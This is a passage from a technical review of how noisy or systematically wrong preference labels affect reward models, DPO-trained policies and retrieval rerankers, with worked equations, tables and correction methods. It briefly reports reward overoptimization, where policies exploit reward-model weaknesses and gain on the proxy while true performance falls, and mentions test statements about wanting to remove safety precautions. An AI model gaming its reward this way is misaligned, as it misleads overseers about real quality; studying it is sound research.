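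The paper's theory describes when such estimation errors matter. Let $\epsilon$ be the average squared error of the learned rewards. Regret is at most a constant times

$$\epsilon^{\,1/(3-2\alpha)},$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the best action usually wins by a clear margin. If the squared error falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of only 10 when $\alpha$ is near 0, but by nearly 1,000 when $\alpha$ is near 1. Small errors in reward rarely change the choice when the best candidate is far ahead.

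Sun and colleagues varied annotator skill so that 5 to 38 per cent of 40,000 simulated labels were wrong, mostly on close pairs. They tested each reward model by having it pick the best of 500 responses. Standard Bradley–Terry models did best when fewer than 10 per cent of labels were wrong. Above that, their performance fell more than that of classifiers trained to predict separately whether each response had won or lost. Training on pairs from the same prompt often failed to produce a useful reward model when both responses came from the middle of a ranked list of ten. The better response was still labelled the winner more often, but the signal was too weak to learn from.

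None of these experiments reversed labels on a recognisable kind of pair. Frankel and colleagues came closest by using proxy labels whose errors depended on length and formatting. The less accurate of those labels did harm when pooled with human labels.

### When a stable benchmark score is misleading

Benchmarks such as RewardBench count how often a reward model orders a pair correctly, so they measure only the sign of the margin. Randomly flipped labels can halve a margin without changing the benchmark score. Like the shrinkage caused by ties, this matters only when a system uses the size of the reward, for instance to discard documents whose reward is below a fixed threshold.

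A systematic error can have little effect on a benchmark score if the benchmark contains few of the affected pairs. Suppose a reward model orders 90 per cent of pairs correctly, but learns the reverse preference for tables and gets 10 per cent of table pairs right. If tables appear in 2 per cent of the benchmark, its score falls by 1.6 points, which is within the ordinary variation between runs in the HelpSteer2 experiment. The same model would be useless for a collection of statistical reports, where most good answers come from tables.

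Calibration error is also an unreliable guide to how much performance a policy will lose by optimizing against a flawed reward model. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models by randomly flipping different shares of the training labels, and treated each in turn as the ground truth for the other nine. They then compared the reward models' measured errors with the policies' performance loss. With five responses per prompt, accuracy had a rank correlation of about 0.66 with that loss, both when the policy picked the best of several responses and when it learned by reinforcement learning. The correlations for expected calibration error were only 0.17 and 0.06, respectively.

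Reward models with similar accuracy still led to quite different policies. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that ranking accuracy is too coarse a measure because different reward errors affect policy training in different ways.

A stable benchmark score is good evidence that label noise hasn't changed how the reward model ranks the kinds of pair the benchmark contains. To test robustness more broadly, a builder needs pairs with checked labels from the intended use, and needs to report accuracy separately for each kind of question and document. Comparing average margins before and after adding noise would also show whether the margins have shrunk, which accuracy doesn't measure.

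### Whether accuracy predicts the trained model

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested which measures of a reward model predict the quality of a language model trained with it. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 pairs of responses with votes from Chatbot Arena users. It also contains 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and instruction following. Each of these prompts has 32 responses from a single model, which makes right and wrong answers look alike. The researchers dropped most prompts on which nearly all the responses were right or nearly all were wrong.

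Nine reward models then scored the same 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each model's highest-scoring response became the winner, and a response at a randomly drawn rank became the loser. Frick and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of pairs with DPO and collected 12,190 votes on the results. The best of the nine trained models received an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model. Four scored slightly below the original, but within the margin of error.

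Accuracy on the human votes predicted these scores best, with a reported correlation of 0.77. Average accuracy on the checkable answers was less predictive, with a correlation of about 0.60 when calculated from the scores printed in the paper. How well a reward model ranked 20 chatbots overall had almost no relation to the outcome. Arabzadeh and Clarke found a similar gap between ranking whole search systems and ordering individual pairs.

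These correlations come from nine reward models, one base model and one training method. With nine points, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues compared many measures before identifying the best. The test also favours human preference because both the benchmark labels and the final scores came from votes on the same website. When the researchers adjusted the final scores for style, the correlations with human-vote accuracy fell slightly and those with correctness did not change. For a question-answering system, where the aim is a true answer, the experiment gives no reason to prefer human votes to checked correctness.

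RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with the outcome among these nine models. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues also found that existing benchmarks only weakly predicted how well trained policies performed. A newer benchmark, *RewardEval*, uses new human prompts, and models score about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on RewardBench. Accuracy on *RewardEval* correlates highly with how well reward models later perform, both in choosing among several responses and in reinforcement learning.

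Frick and colleagues also compared ways of combining a reward model's scores across categories such as mathematics, programming and hard prompts. For nearly every measure, a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 for accuracy. They attribute this to the language model's ability to exploit any weakness in the reward model during training. A systematic labelling error creates such a weakness, which an average over all categories can hide.

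## What noisy labels do to trained policies

For two of the retrieval methods described earlier, researchers ran experiments that changed the labelling rule but kept the model, candidates and loss the same. These experiments show how the errors of real proxies affect a policy, but not how many errors there were. In most experiments on chat, summaries and mathematics, researchers instead add errors at a known rate, and these errors are usually simpler than those a retrieval proxy makes.

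### One reranker, four labelling rules

Chang and colleagues trained the same reranker on four sets of pairs, all taken from the reranker's own top ten documents. They chose the pairs in one set with the correctness rule and those in another with the REPLUG-style likelihood rule. The other two sets were controls. One used the reranker's first choice as the winner and its last choice as the loser, and the other used a random winner and loser.

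After training, the reranker chose one document per question, and a frozen generator used it to answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for generators with 4 billion and 2 billion parameters, averaged over three runs. VQA-X has yes/no questions about images, and A-OKVQA has multiple-choice questions that need outside knowledge. These results are for a reranker trained with the triplet loss, which is zero once the winner scores at least 0.2 above the loser.

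| Training labels | VQA-X, 4B | A-OKVQA, 4B | VQA-X, 2B | A-OKVQA, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 85.0 | 90.3 | 79.8 |
| Reranker's own order | 94.7 | 85.1 | 90.2 | 79.8 |
| Random | 93.0 | 82.8 | 89.1 | 77.0 |
| Answer likelihood | 95.9 | 82.0 | 92.4 | 77.0 |
| Answer correctness | 96.3 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 84.7 |

Correctness labels did best in every column, even though the rule trains on fewer pairs because it skips questions whose ten documents all lead to the same outcome. The figures for the smaller generator need a caveat because they match, down to the standard deviations, results that the paper reports elsewhere for runs that rebuilt the pairs during training. Without rebuilding, the figures are 94.4 and 82.2, still higher than under any other rule.

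Rebuilding the pairs with the updated reranker raised the larger generator's A-OKVQA accuracy from 87.0 to 89.6 per cent. Longer training may explain part of the gain. The 87.0 matches the figure from the main comparison, which ran for two epochs (passes through the data), whereas the rebuilding test ran for four, according to the paper.

Random labels did harm because the reranker's existing order was already useful, and training on them made it worse. If winner and loser are random, the average triplet loss is the same for any score gap up to 0.2 and grows beyond that, so training pushes the documents' scores closer together. Chang and colleagues also tried a squared-error loss, which pulls every winner's score towards 1 and every loser's towards 0. With random labels, it pulls every score towards 0.5. Their version of DPO measures each margin against the original reranker's margin, so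 random labels favour keeping the original order. DPO lost the least from random labels on both datasets with both generators. On A-OKVQA with the larger generator, it lost 1.4 points, compared with 2.3 for the triplet loss and 4.1 for squared error.

Likelihood labels produced a different pattern from random labels. On A-OKVQA, policies trained on them scored between 82.0 and 82.7 per cent with the larger generator and 77.0 per cent with the smaller one, whichever loss was used. The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.3 points, compared with up to 1.4 for random labels. Systematic errors should produce this pattern, since they push every run in the same wrong direction under every loss.

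### Why likelihood labels helped on one dataset and hurt on the other

Likelihood labels raised accuracy on VQA-X with both generators and lowered it on A-OKVQA with both. One possible cause of the drop is the spurious pairs that the likelihood rule creates when two documents lead to the same outcome. These are easier to count in a test with a pool of only two documents, because the likelihood and correctness rules can then differ only in which document wins and whether the question yields a pair. In this test, the larger generator still reached 86.2 per cent accuracy on A-OKVQA with correctness labels, compared with 81.5 per cent with likelihood labels.

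If each of the two documents leads to the right answer about 85 per cent of the time, their outcomes can differ on at most 30 per cent of questions. At least 70 per cent of the likelihood rule's pairs were then spurious when judged by true correctness. But the same calculation gives about 90 per cent for VQA-X, where the labels helped, so spurious pairs can't be the whole explanation.

Chang and colleagues blame the correct earlier tokens that likelihood scoring gives the model, but these matter only when an answer is longer than one token, and "yes" and "no" are usually single tokens.

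The number of options may matter too. On a yes/no question, if nearly all the probability goes to the two words, the right answer wins exactly when its probability exceeds one half. A document that leads to a right answer therefore always has a higher likelihood score than one that leads to a wrong answer, and the two rules can't rank them in opposite orders. With four options, opposite rankings are possible. Suppose with document A the generator gives the right option a probability of 0.40 and each of the others 0.20, so it answers correctly. With document B it gives the right option 0.45 and one wrong option 0.50, so it answers wrongly. The likelihood rule still ranks B above A, because the right option has a higher probability with B.

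Neither explanation has been tested directly, and the datasets differ in other ways. Measuring the flip rate between the two sets of labels on questions where the documents' outcomes differ would help to decide between the explanations.

The correctness labels also had an advantage because the same generator was used to produce them and to run the test. This is intended for a system with one fixed generator, and Chang and colleagues say that the reranker is specific to its generator. But the results don't show whether the reranker learned to find good evidence or learned that generator's tendencies. The labelling also kept lucky answers, and the comparison has no run without a document to show how many questions the generator could already answer. The gains therefore mean that the labels were right often enough to help this generator, though many could still have been wrong.

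### Query rewriters and the wording of answers

The AdaQR experiments allow a similar comparison for query rewriters, and an earlier table showed their QReCC and TopiOCQA results. Zhang and colleagues started from a rewriter trained to imitate example rewrites for QReCC questions, then applied DPO on each of four datasets with three kinds of label. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the gold passage with BM25. Its second column gives the average $F_1$ overlap between the known answers and their gold passages.

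| Dataset | Overlap | Before DPO | Gold-passage labels | Answer likelihood | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC | 0.704 | 0.459 | 0.519 | 0.523 | 0.505 |
| Doc2Dial | 0.525 | 0.560 | 0.606 | 0.599 | 0.580 |
| MultiDoc2Dial | 0.522 | 0.514 | 0.557 | 0.556 | 0.523 |
| TopiOCQA | 0.392 | 0.163 | 0.206 | 0.205 | 0.131 |

As the overlap falls, the gain from word-overlap labels shrinks from 0.046 to 0.020 and then 0.009, and on TopiOCQA it becomes a loss of 0.032. When people answer in their own words, the passage that shares the most words with the answer is often not the gold one, so a rewrite that ranks the gold passage first can be labelled worse than one that retrieves the passage with more shared words.

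Four datasets can't isolate the effect of wording, though, because TopiOCQA and MultiDoc2Dial, where word overlap did worst, are also the two whose conversations move between topics and draw on several documents. The harm on TopiOCQA is well established, because scores also fell with a dense retriever (from 0.256 to 0.219) and with a rewriter first trained on TopiOCQA (from 0.177 to 0.168 with BM25).

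Rewriters trained on likelihood labels scored nearly the same as those trained on gold labels in every row, but that doesn't show that the two sets of labels agree pair by pair. Two sets that are each right on 80 per cent of pairs could produce rewriters with the same score while agreeing with each other on anything from 60 to 100 per cent of pairs. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68 per cent.

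The TopiOCQA results contain a sign of such a difference. The rewriters trained on gold and likelihood labels had almost the same reciprocal rank, 0.206 and 0.205. The gold-trained rewriter found the gold passage in the first 100 results for more questions (65.1 per cent against 61.3), but the likelihood-trained one ranked it first slightly more often (13.4 per cent against 12.8). The two had learned somewhat different things, whose effects on reciprocal rank nearly cancelled out. These results favour gold labels for a system with a reranker that reads 100 passages, and slightly favour likelihood labels for one that passes only the first passage to a generator.

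Likelihood labels can also yield more pairs, because they can cover questions with no gold passage. In a further test on QReCC, Zhang and colleagues kept only the pair with the largest score gap for each question. Using 40 per cent of the likelihood pairs did about as well as using all the gold pairs, even though that was 22 per cent fewer pairs, so the advantage of likelihood labels was not only their volume. Adding more likelihood pairs brought further gains.

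All these scores measure retrieval, while Chang and colleagues measured answers. AdaQR also averages the likelihood over five passages and drops pairs with close scores, and the A-OKVQA experiment did neither. So the success of likelihood labels in one study doesn't contradict their failure in the other, and the two results together are a reason to test a proxy on the task it will serve.

### A reversed pair in the DPO gradient

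The rewriters above learned by DPO, and its gradient shows what one wrong label does. Let $m$ be the policy's margin on a pair, $\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l)$. The gradient of the loss on that pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

Each gradient descent step makes the labelled winner more probable relative to the labelled loser, so if the pair is reversed, the step favours the worse output. At the start of training every margin is zero, so reversed and correct pairs all have the same weight, $\sigma(0) = 0.5$.

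Reversed pairs gain weight in training as the policy learns the correct preference. Suppose the policy has learned from correct pairs to favour the better output by a margin of 1. Each further correct pair then has a weight of 0.27, and each reversed pair has a weight of 0.73. If a fifth of the labels are reversed, correct pairs push the margin up with a strength of 0.8 × 0.27 = 0.22, while reversed pairs push it down with a strength of 0.2 × 0.73 = 0.15, so the policy still improves. At a margin of 1.39, both strengths are 0.16 and the policy stops improving. Random flips limit a reward model's margin in the same way.

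A policy's output probabilities depend on both that margin and $\beta$. The ideal DPO policy given earlier for spurious pairs multiplies the odds of the better output by $\big((1-e)/e\big)^{1/\beta}$, where $e$ is the flip rate for that kind of pair. The table gives the probability that the ideal policy produces the better output, assuming that clean labels are always right and that the reference policy produces the better and the worse output equally often.

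| Labels flipped | Fitted margin | Pair ordered correctly? | Better output, $\beta = 0.5$ | Better output, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | Yes | 99% | Above 99.9% |
| 20% | 1.39 | Yes | 94% | Above 99.9% |
| 30% | 0.85 | Yes | 84% | Above 99.9% |
| 40% | 0.41 | Yes | 69% | 98% |
| 50% | 0 | Tie | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | −0.41 | No | 31% | 2% |

An accuracy test measures only the third column, which doesn't change until half the labels are wrong. The policy with $\beta = 0.5$ gets worse from the first row on, slowly at first and then faster. Real training stops well short of these limits and has too few labels to match the frequencies exactly, so the numbers are only a guide to the shape of the curve.

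### Random errors in preference training

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the effect of label errors on two tasks, summarizing forum posts and replying helpfully in a conversation. They treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as ground truth. A much smaller language model generated eight outputs per prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with error rates from 5 to 50 per cent, trained the small model on them by DPO with $\beta = 0.5$, and counted how often the reward model scored the trained model's output higher than the original model's.

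Adding 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30 per cent, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40 per cent. Training still helped slightly at 45 per cent noise but did harm at 50. The idealised table shows a similar pattern for $\beta = 0.5$, with a drop of 10 points between 20 and 30 per cent noise and 19 between 40 and 50. Gao and colleagues also collected noise rates that other papers had reported for labels from people, language models and reward models. Most lie between about 20 and 40 per cent, where the win rate is beginning to fall faster.

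Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of label noise. Random noise flipped every label with the same probability. Stochastic noise drew each label from a Bradley–Terry model, with a temperature that made the choice less predictable. Gaussian noise added a random amount to each output's reward before comparing the two. They conclude that the noise rate matters more than the type, because all three types did about the same harm at the same overall rate.

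That conclusion is too broad. Stochastic and Gaussian noise mislabel close pairs more often than clear ones, but on average the better output still wins more often than it loses. The last row of the table describes a harder case, in which most labels are wrong on some kind of pair, and none of the three noise types produces this. Many later tests also rely on random flips. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for example, swaps 5 to 30 per cent of winners and losers at random. *When Human Preferences Flip* is closer to the harder case because it flips exactly the pairs whose estimated flip probability passes a threshold.

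*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) gives a theory of such experiments. It covers DPO and related losses, and describes a policy after a limited number of training steps, as in practice, rather than at the lowest possible loss. The paper uses two noise models. In the mislabelled model, each label flips with probability $\epsilon$. In the uncertain model, the better output is labelled as preferred with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\omega)$, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in reward and a larger $\omega$ brings the labels closer to coin tosses. The uncertain model is the same as Gao and colleagues' stochastic noise.

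Im and Li assume that the model's internal vectors for the prompts form two clusters on a sphere, one for each of two possible preferred answers. Let $N$ be the number of training samples, $d$ the number of dimensions and $\gamma$ a measure of how tightly each cluster gathers around its centre. If the clusters point in sufficiently different directions and

$$\epsilon \le \frac12 - \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

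then with high probability the trained model misorders at most a share

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

of new pairs, where $c$ is a constant. The flip rate doesn't appear in the second formula. As long as it stays below the limit in the first, noise leaves the guarantee untouched, and more data brings the limit closer to one half. Tightness matters a great deal. With 4,096 dimensions, as in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the exponential is 0.37 for $\gamma = 0.05$, 0.02 for $\gamma = 0.1$ and less than one in a million for $\gamma = 0.2$.

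The experiments used short statements that a person with a given trait would or wouldn't make. The two clusters of statements lay far apart in the model for one trait, a willingness to make acausal trades, and closer together for another, a desire to remove safety precautions. Accuracy on acausal trades held up to a higher flip rate, while accuracy on removing safety precautions soon fell almost linearly. An instruction-tuned model separated both traits best and tolerated the most noise, and a smaller model did worst on both measures.

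These tests and the theorem concern whether the trained model orders held-out pairs correctly. This is closer to testing a reward model's accuracy than to Gao and colleagues' test of new text, which may be why the results show more tolerance of label noise. The training data are also fixed in advance, and Im and Li leave open what happens when a policy's new outputs receive new labels.

An average flip rate is a safe summary of label noise only if the errors are spread evenly. Im and Li expect the theorem to hold with the average rate when each sample has its own flip rate, but that can't be right in general. Suppose 60 per cent of the labels in one cluster flip and none in the other, so the average is 30 per cent. If the clusters are orthogonal, the first gradient step moves the model towards the wrong answer for the first cluster and the right answer for the second, and the model misorders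 about half of new pairs.

### Errors from a weak judge

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied more natural errors in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model to solve school mathematics problems using half of a dataset, then had it write solutions, many of them wrong, for the other half. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate those solutions. A judge built on the smaller model then compared pairs of the larger model's answers, and they trained the larger model on these judgements with DPO. They repeated the comparisons and DPO training with fresh answers in each round.

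Accuracy was 35.9 per cent after the first round and 34.1 per cent after the fourth. When the researchers replaced the small judge with one that checked answers against the known solution, DPO improved the same starting model. The small judge's errors were therefore enough to cancel the benefit of preference training, even though DPO used only the judge's most confident 15 per cent of verdicts. When DPO used all the verdicts, accuracy after one round was 32 per cent instead of 36.

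The effect of $\beta$ depended on the quality of the verdicts. With correct verdicts, a small $\beta$ worked best because it let the model move far from its flawed starting point. With the small judge, a small $\beta$ reduced accuracy, and only a narrow range of larger values brought any gain. Ye and colleagues attribute the decline to overoptimization, in which a policy keeps improving on the measure used to train it while its true performance falls. A large $\beta$ prevents this but also blocks the large changes the model needs.

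Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that a larger $\beta$ did not reduce the harm from noise and sometimes added to it. The idealised table may explain why the two results differ. When most labels of a kind are right, a smaller $\beta$ gives a better policy in every row, but when most are wrong it gives a much worse one, because it turns a slight majority of wrong labels into a near-certain preference for the worse output. Gao and colleagues' labels were mostly right for every kind, whereas a small model that repeats the same reasoning mistake probably gives mostly wrong labels for some kinds. This explanation remains a conjecture, because Ye and colleagues did not count the judge's errors by type of problem, and they also trained over several rounds while Gao and colleagues trained once.

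The verdicts were of some use in correcting training data. Ye and colleagues also had the judge decide whether to replace each flawed training solution with one written by the larger model, then trained a new model from scratch on the corrected set. Accuracy rose to 38.5 per cent after three rounds and was 37.9 per cent after the fourth. These comparisons may have been easier because the judge saw only pairs with different final answers. Three versions of DPO designed for noisy labels all lost accuracy between the first and fourth rounds. One of them, from *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), assumes that labels are flipped at random at a known rate.

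A smaller study replaced the small models with online workers, who had one to two minutes to write each answer to 1,000 everyday instructions and 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. DPO did improve a 70-billion-parameter model in this study. The model improved quickly and then levelled off with a small $\beta$, and improved slowly with a large one. Ye and colleagues note that this looks most like their simulations with reliable comparisons, so the workers could evidently still tell a better answer from a worse one. The experiment therefore isn't evidence that hurried human judgements make DPO fail, and it covers only two rounds. A retrieval proxy that wrongly scores the same kind of document every time is more like the small judge than the workers.

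### Tolerant reward models and sensitive policies

Shen and colleagues found that reward models tolerate 30 to 40 per cent flipped labels. Gao and colleagues found that policies also declined slowly when noise was below 30 per cent. They warn that 10 points of noise can lower a policy's win rate by 30 points, but that loss occurred only above 40 per cent noise, so the two findings need not conflict.

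The rest of the difference probably comes from what each test measures. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), accuracy understated the effect of label noise on two reward models trained on human preference pairs. Wu flipped up to half of the labels at random. With 10 per cent of labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Its average margin had halved by the time 16 per cent were flipped, and the larger model's by the time 33 per cent were. As with the shrinkage caused by ties, smaller margins make the reward count for less against the penalty for straying from the reference policy.

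Wu also tested whether the smaller margins had their supposed consequences. Each reward model chose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and the reward model trained on unflipped labels scored the choices. The benefit of choosing fell as the flip rate rose and was zero at 50 per cent. But every reward model, even the one trained at the 50 per cent flip rate, scored its own choices higher when it had more responses to choose from, so a builder who watched only those scores would have seen apparent progress at every flip rate.

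However, this test can't show that shrinking margins cause the worse choices. Halving every score leaves the highest-scoring response the same, so a worse choice means the order of the responses has changed. Accuracy on ordinary pairs misses some of these changes because selection depends on the order of the top responses, which is the hardest to get right. The responses also came from a different source than the training pairs. Wu found that scores followed length more closely as noise increased, with a correlation of 0.16 on clean labels and 0.39 at 50 per cent flips. This link between score and length affects the choice of the highest of 64 scores far more than the ordering of two responses.

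Noisy labels can weaken a policy in two ways. They can shrink the margins, so the policy changes too little, or put responses in the wrong order, so it changes in the wrong direction. The algebra of DPO shows that random flips have the first effect, and Gao and colleagues' results are consistent with it, although they didn't measure the margins. Ye and colleagues' results are consistent with the second. None of these experiments trained a reward model and a policy on the same corrupted labels and tracked both, so how much each effect contributes is unknown.

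The choice of which pairs to corrupt also mattered in Wu's experiments. Reversing the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30 per cent with the largest left it mostly intact. Wu suggests that reward models learn mostly from close pairs. The result is hard to reconcile with Brocai and Becker's simulation, in which mistakes on far-apart pairs did more harm to the overall ranking. It also differs from Gao and colleagues' finding that noise on close pairs is no worse than noise spread evenly, because their labels were still right more often than not, even on close pairs, while Wu reversed every label in the chosen group.

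## Correcting for label noise, and what each method assumes

A label doesn't show whether it is wrong, so every correction method assumes something about the errors. Filters assume that errors are concentrated in pairs with narrow margins or disagreement between judges. Corrected loss functions assume a flip rate, either for the whole dataset or for each pair. Other methods assume that a wrong label conflicts with the labels of similar items. Systematic errors can violate all of these assumptions.

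### Filtering pairs before training

A margin threshold removes pairs whose proxy scores are close, so only pairs that are easy for the proxy remain. One experiment in *When Human Preferences Flip* removed UltraFeedback pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 or less, which left only 42,400 of 61,100 training pairs. It filtered the test pairs the same way, so its accuracy figures don't cover close pairs. A reranker constantly has to order close candidates, because its shortlist contains only documents that the retriever scored highly.

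A threshold can also concentrate systematic errors. Suppose a proxy reverses 150 of 1,000 pairs. In 100 of them the error is random and the margin is small. In the other 50 the better document is a table, and the proxy scores the table 0 and the other document 1. Dropping the 500 pairs with the smallest margins removes all 100 random errors and lowers the flip rate from 15 to 10 per cent. But all 50 table pairs remain, so their share of the training data doubles from 5 to 10 per cent.

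Requiring unanimous judges removes every pair on which the judges disagree. The test by Ryu and colleagues suggested that this keeps more of the pairs that are clear to people. However, it can't remove mistakes that all the judges share, such as length errors if they all favour longer documents. The filter also discards pairs in which a short document convinced one judge but not the others, and those pairs would have counteracted the bias.

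A builder can also subtract the score the generator gets without any document. As with the gain in TRIO, this doesn't change which candidate wins, so it is useful only as a filter, for example by keeping a pair only if the winner beats the no-document answer. This rule removes questions the generator can answer from memory, along with the spurious pairs that a likelihood score creates for them. It also removes pairs in which one document leaves a right answer unchanged and the other makes it wrong, although these would teach a reranker to avoid misleading documents. Most of the remaining questions are ones the generator can't answer alone but can answer from an explicit document, so the pairs are again easy.

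The rule does little about lucky guesses if the builder samples the no-document answer only once. In the earlier yes/no example, sampled answers reversed one in five ordered pairs. If the no-document answer is an independent coin toss, requiring it to be wrong halves the data and leaves the flip rate at one in five. By sampling several no-document answers, the builder could see that the generator is guessing, then drop the question or sample more answers per document.

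### One flip rate for every pair

Instead of removing pairs, a builder can keep them all and change the loss. The simplest assumption is that every label flips with the same known probability $e$, which is below one half. Write $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the plain DPO loss at a margin of $m$ in favour of the labelled winner. Conservative DPO, which applies label smoothing to preference pairs, uses

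$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = (1-e)\,\ell(m) + e\,\ell(-m).$$

Robust DPO, the method that *Provably Robust DPO* introduced, subtracts the second term instead of adding it and rescales the result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(m) - e\,\ell(-m)}{1-2e}.$$

With a trained margin of 2 and a flip rate of 0.2, the plain loss is $\ell(2) = 0.13$, and $\ell(-2)$ is 2.13. The smoothed loss is 0.8 × 0.13 + 0.2 × 2.13 = 0.53. The debiased loss of robust DPO is (0.8 × 0.13 − 0.2 × 2.13)/0.6 = −0.54. The table gives the three losses at other margins.

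| Trained margin | Plain | Smoothed | Debiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 1.73 | 2.79 |
| 1.39 | 0.22 | 0.50 | −0.24 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.54 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 2.00 | −3.33 |

Smoothing treats each label as 80 per cent of a vote for the winner and 20 per cent for the loser. The smoothed loss is therefore lowest when the model gives the winner a probability of 0.8, a margin of $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. Above that margin, the loser's term in the loss rises faster than the winner's term falls, so training pushes the margin back down.

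The debiased loss has no such turning point. It subtracts $\ell(-m)$ with weight $e/(1-2e)$, which is one third here. At large margins $\ell(-m)$ grows by about 1 for each unit of margin, so each unit lowers the loss by about one third. The loss on a single pair therefore has no lower bound.

The corrected loss still equals, on average, the plain loss on a clean label. If 20% of labels are reversed and the policy's margin for the better output is 2, a correct label has a loss of −0.54 and a reversed label a loss of 2.79. The average is 0.8 × −0.54 + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.13, which matches the plain loss. But the errors cancel only across many similar pairs. A flexible model trained on one label per pair can lower the loss by raising every margin in the direction of its label, even when the label is wrong.

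Smoothing stops the model from becoming certain about any one label, but it doesn't undo the shrinkage that random flips cause. In the earlier example, random flips left 74 per cent of labels in favour of the better output. Smoothing with $e = 0.2$ lowers the target to 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.644, which reduces the fitted margin further, from 1.05 to 0.59, whereas the debiased loss recovers the true margin of 2.20.

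*Provably Robust DPO* proves that the expected reward of its policy falls short of the best policy's by an amount of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of policy parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. The factor $1/(1-2e)$ is 1.25 at a flip rate of 10 per cent, 1.67 at 20 per cent and 5 at 40 per cent. Keeping the bound constant takes the square of that factor in data, the same growth as for recovering a pair's order from randomly flipped labels. The proof assumes random flips at a known rate, a policy whose scores are linear in fixed features, and a starting policy whose outputs cover those features well. For neural networks, the paper's bound on the parameter error contains a term that more data doesn't remove.

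The paper's main test used a GPT-2 model that completed film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the ground truth. The researchers dropped pairs whose scores were within 0.1 of each other and flipped 40 per cent of the remaining labels, which is exactly the kind of noise the method assumes. After 1,000 training steps, robust DPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as plain DPO on clean labels. On the flipped labels, plain DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. Smoothing did help when they instead trained a reward model and then a policy by reinforcement learning. It raised the average reward from 0.78 to 0.87, and the debiased loss raised it to 0.94.

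### A flip probability that depends on the pair

FA-DPO, the method in *When Human Preferences Flip*, replaces the single rate with a probability $\varepsilon$ for each pair. Its loss is the negative log of the probability of the recorded label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FA}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this loss can't exceed $-\log 0.2 = 1.61$, however strongly the policy contradicts the label. At a margin of −2, the pair's weight in the parameter update falls from 0.88 under plain DPO to 0.23. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the pair has no effect, and above 0.5 the update favours the recorded loser.

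A logistic regression estimates $\varepsilon$ from the lengths of the two outputs and from their probabilities and implicit rewards under the policy. After a warm-up, training alternates between this flip model and the policy.

A randomly initialized logistic model, using features of the same kind, determined which pairs were reversed, so the injected errors were systematic. With 40 per cent of UltraFeedback labels reversed, FA-DPO ordered 70.8 per cent of test pairs correctly with a 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 54.1 per cent for the next-best method. The win rates of the two policies' outputs against the starting model were closer, at 69.8 and 67.3 per cent. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rates were 68.5 and 56.1 per cent.

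The test suits FA-DPO because the flips came from the same type of model that it fits. The researchers made the task harder by limiting it to the length features, but a retrieval proxy's errors may depend on tables or yes/no wording, which none of FA-DPO's features record directly.

The features also have the same values when the two outputs are swapped, so the flip model can learn that labels are unreliable when the lengths differ greatly, but not that the longer output wins too often. A builder who suspects a length bias would need a feature that records whether the labelled winner is the longer output.

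Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, start from an outside estimate $q$ of the probability that one output is better. Their method, DPO-PRO, trains against the least favourable probability between $q - \sqrt{\rho q(1-q)}$ and $q + \sqrt{\rho q(1-q)}$, where $\rho$ sets the width. With $\rho = 0.04$, the range is 0.50 to 0.70 for an estimate of 0.60 and 0.91 to 0.99 for an estimate of 0.95. The method discourages confidence on doubtful pairs but changes little when $q$ is near 0 or 1, so it offers little protection if such an estimate is wrong.

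### Using the policy's own margin as evidence

*PLC-DPO* uses the policy's margin to estimate whether each label is right, the label is reversed, or the pair is a tie. It standardizes the margin by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. A high standardized margin $z$ counts as evidence that the label is right, a low $z$ that it is reversed, and a $z$ near zero that the pair is a tie. A softmax turns the scores for these three cases into weights that add up to one. For example, with equal starting weights and all scales set to 1, a $z$ of 2 gives a weight of 0.96 to the label being right and 0.02 to each of the other two cases, while a $z$ of 0 gives one third to each case.

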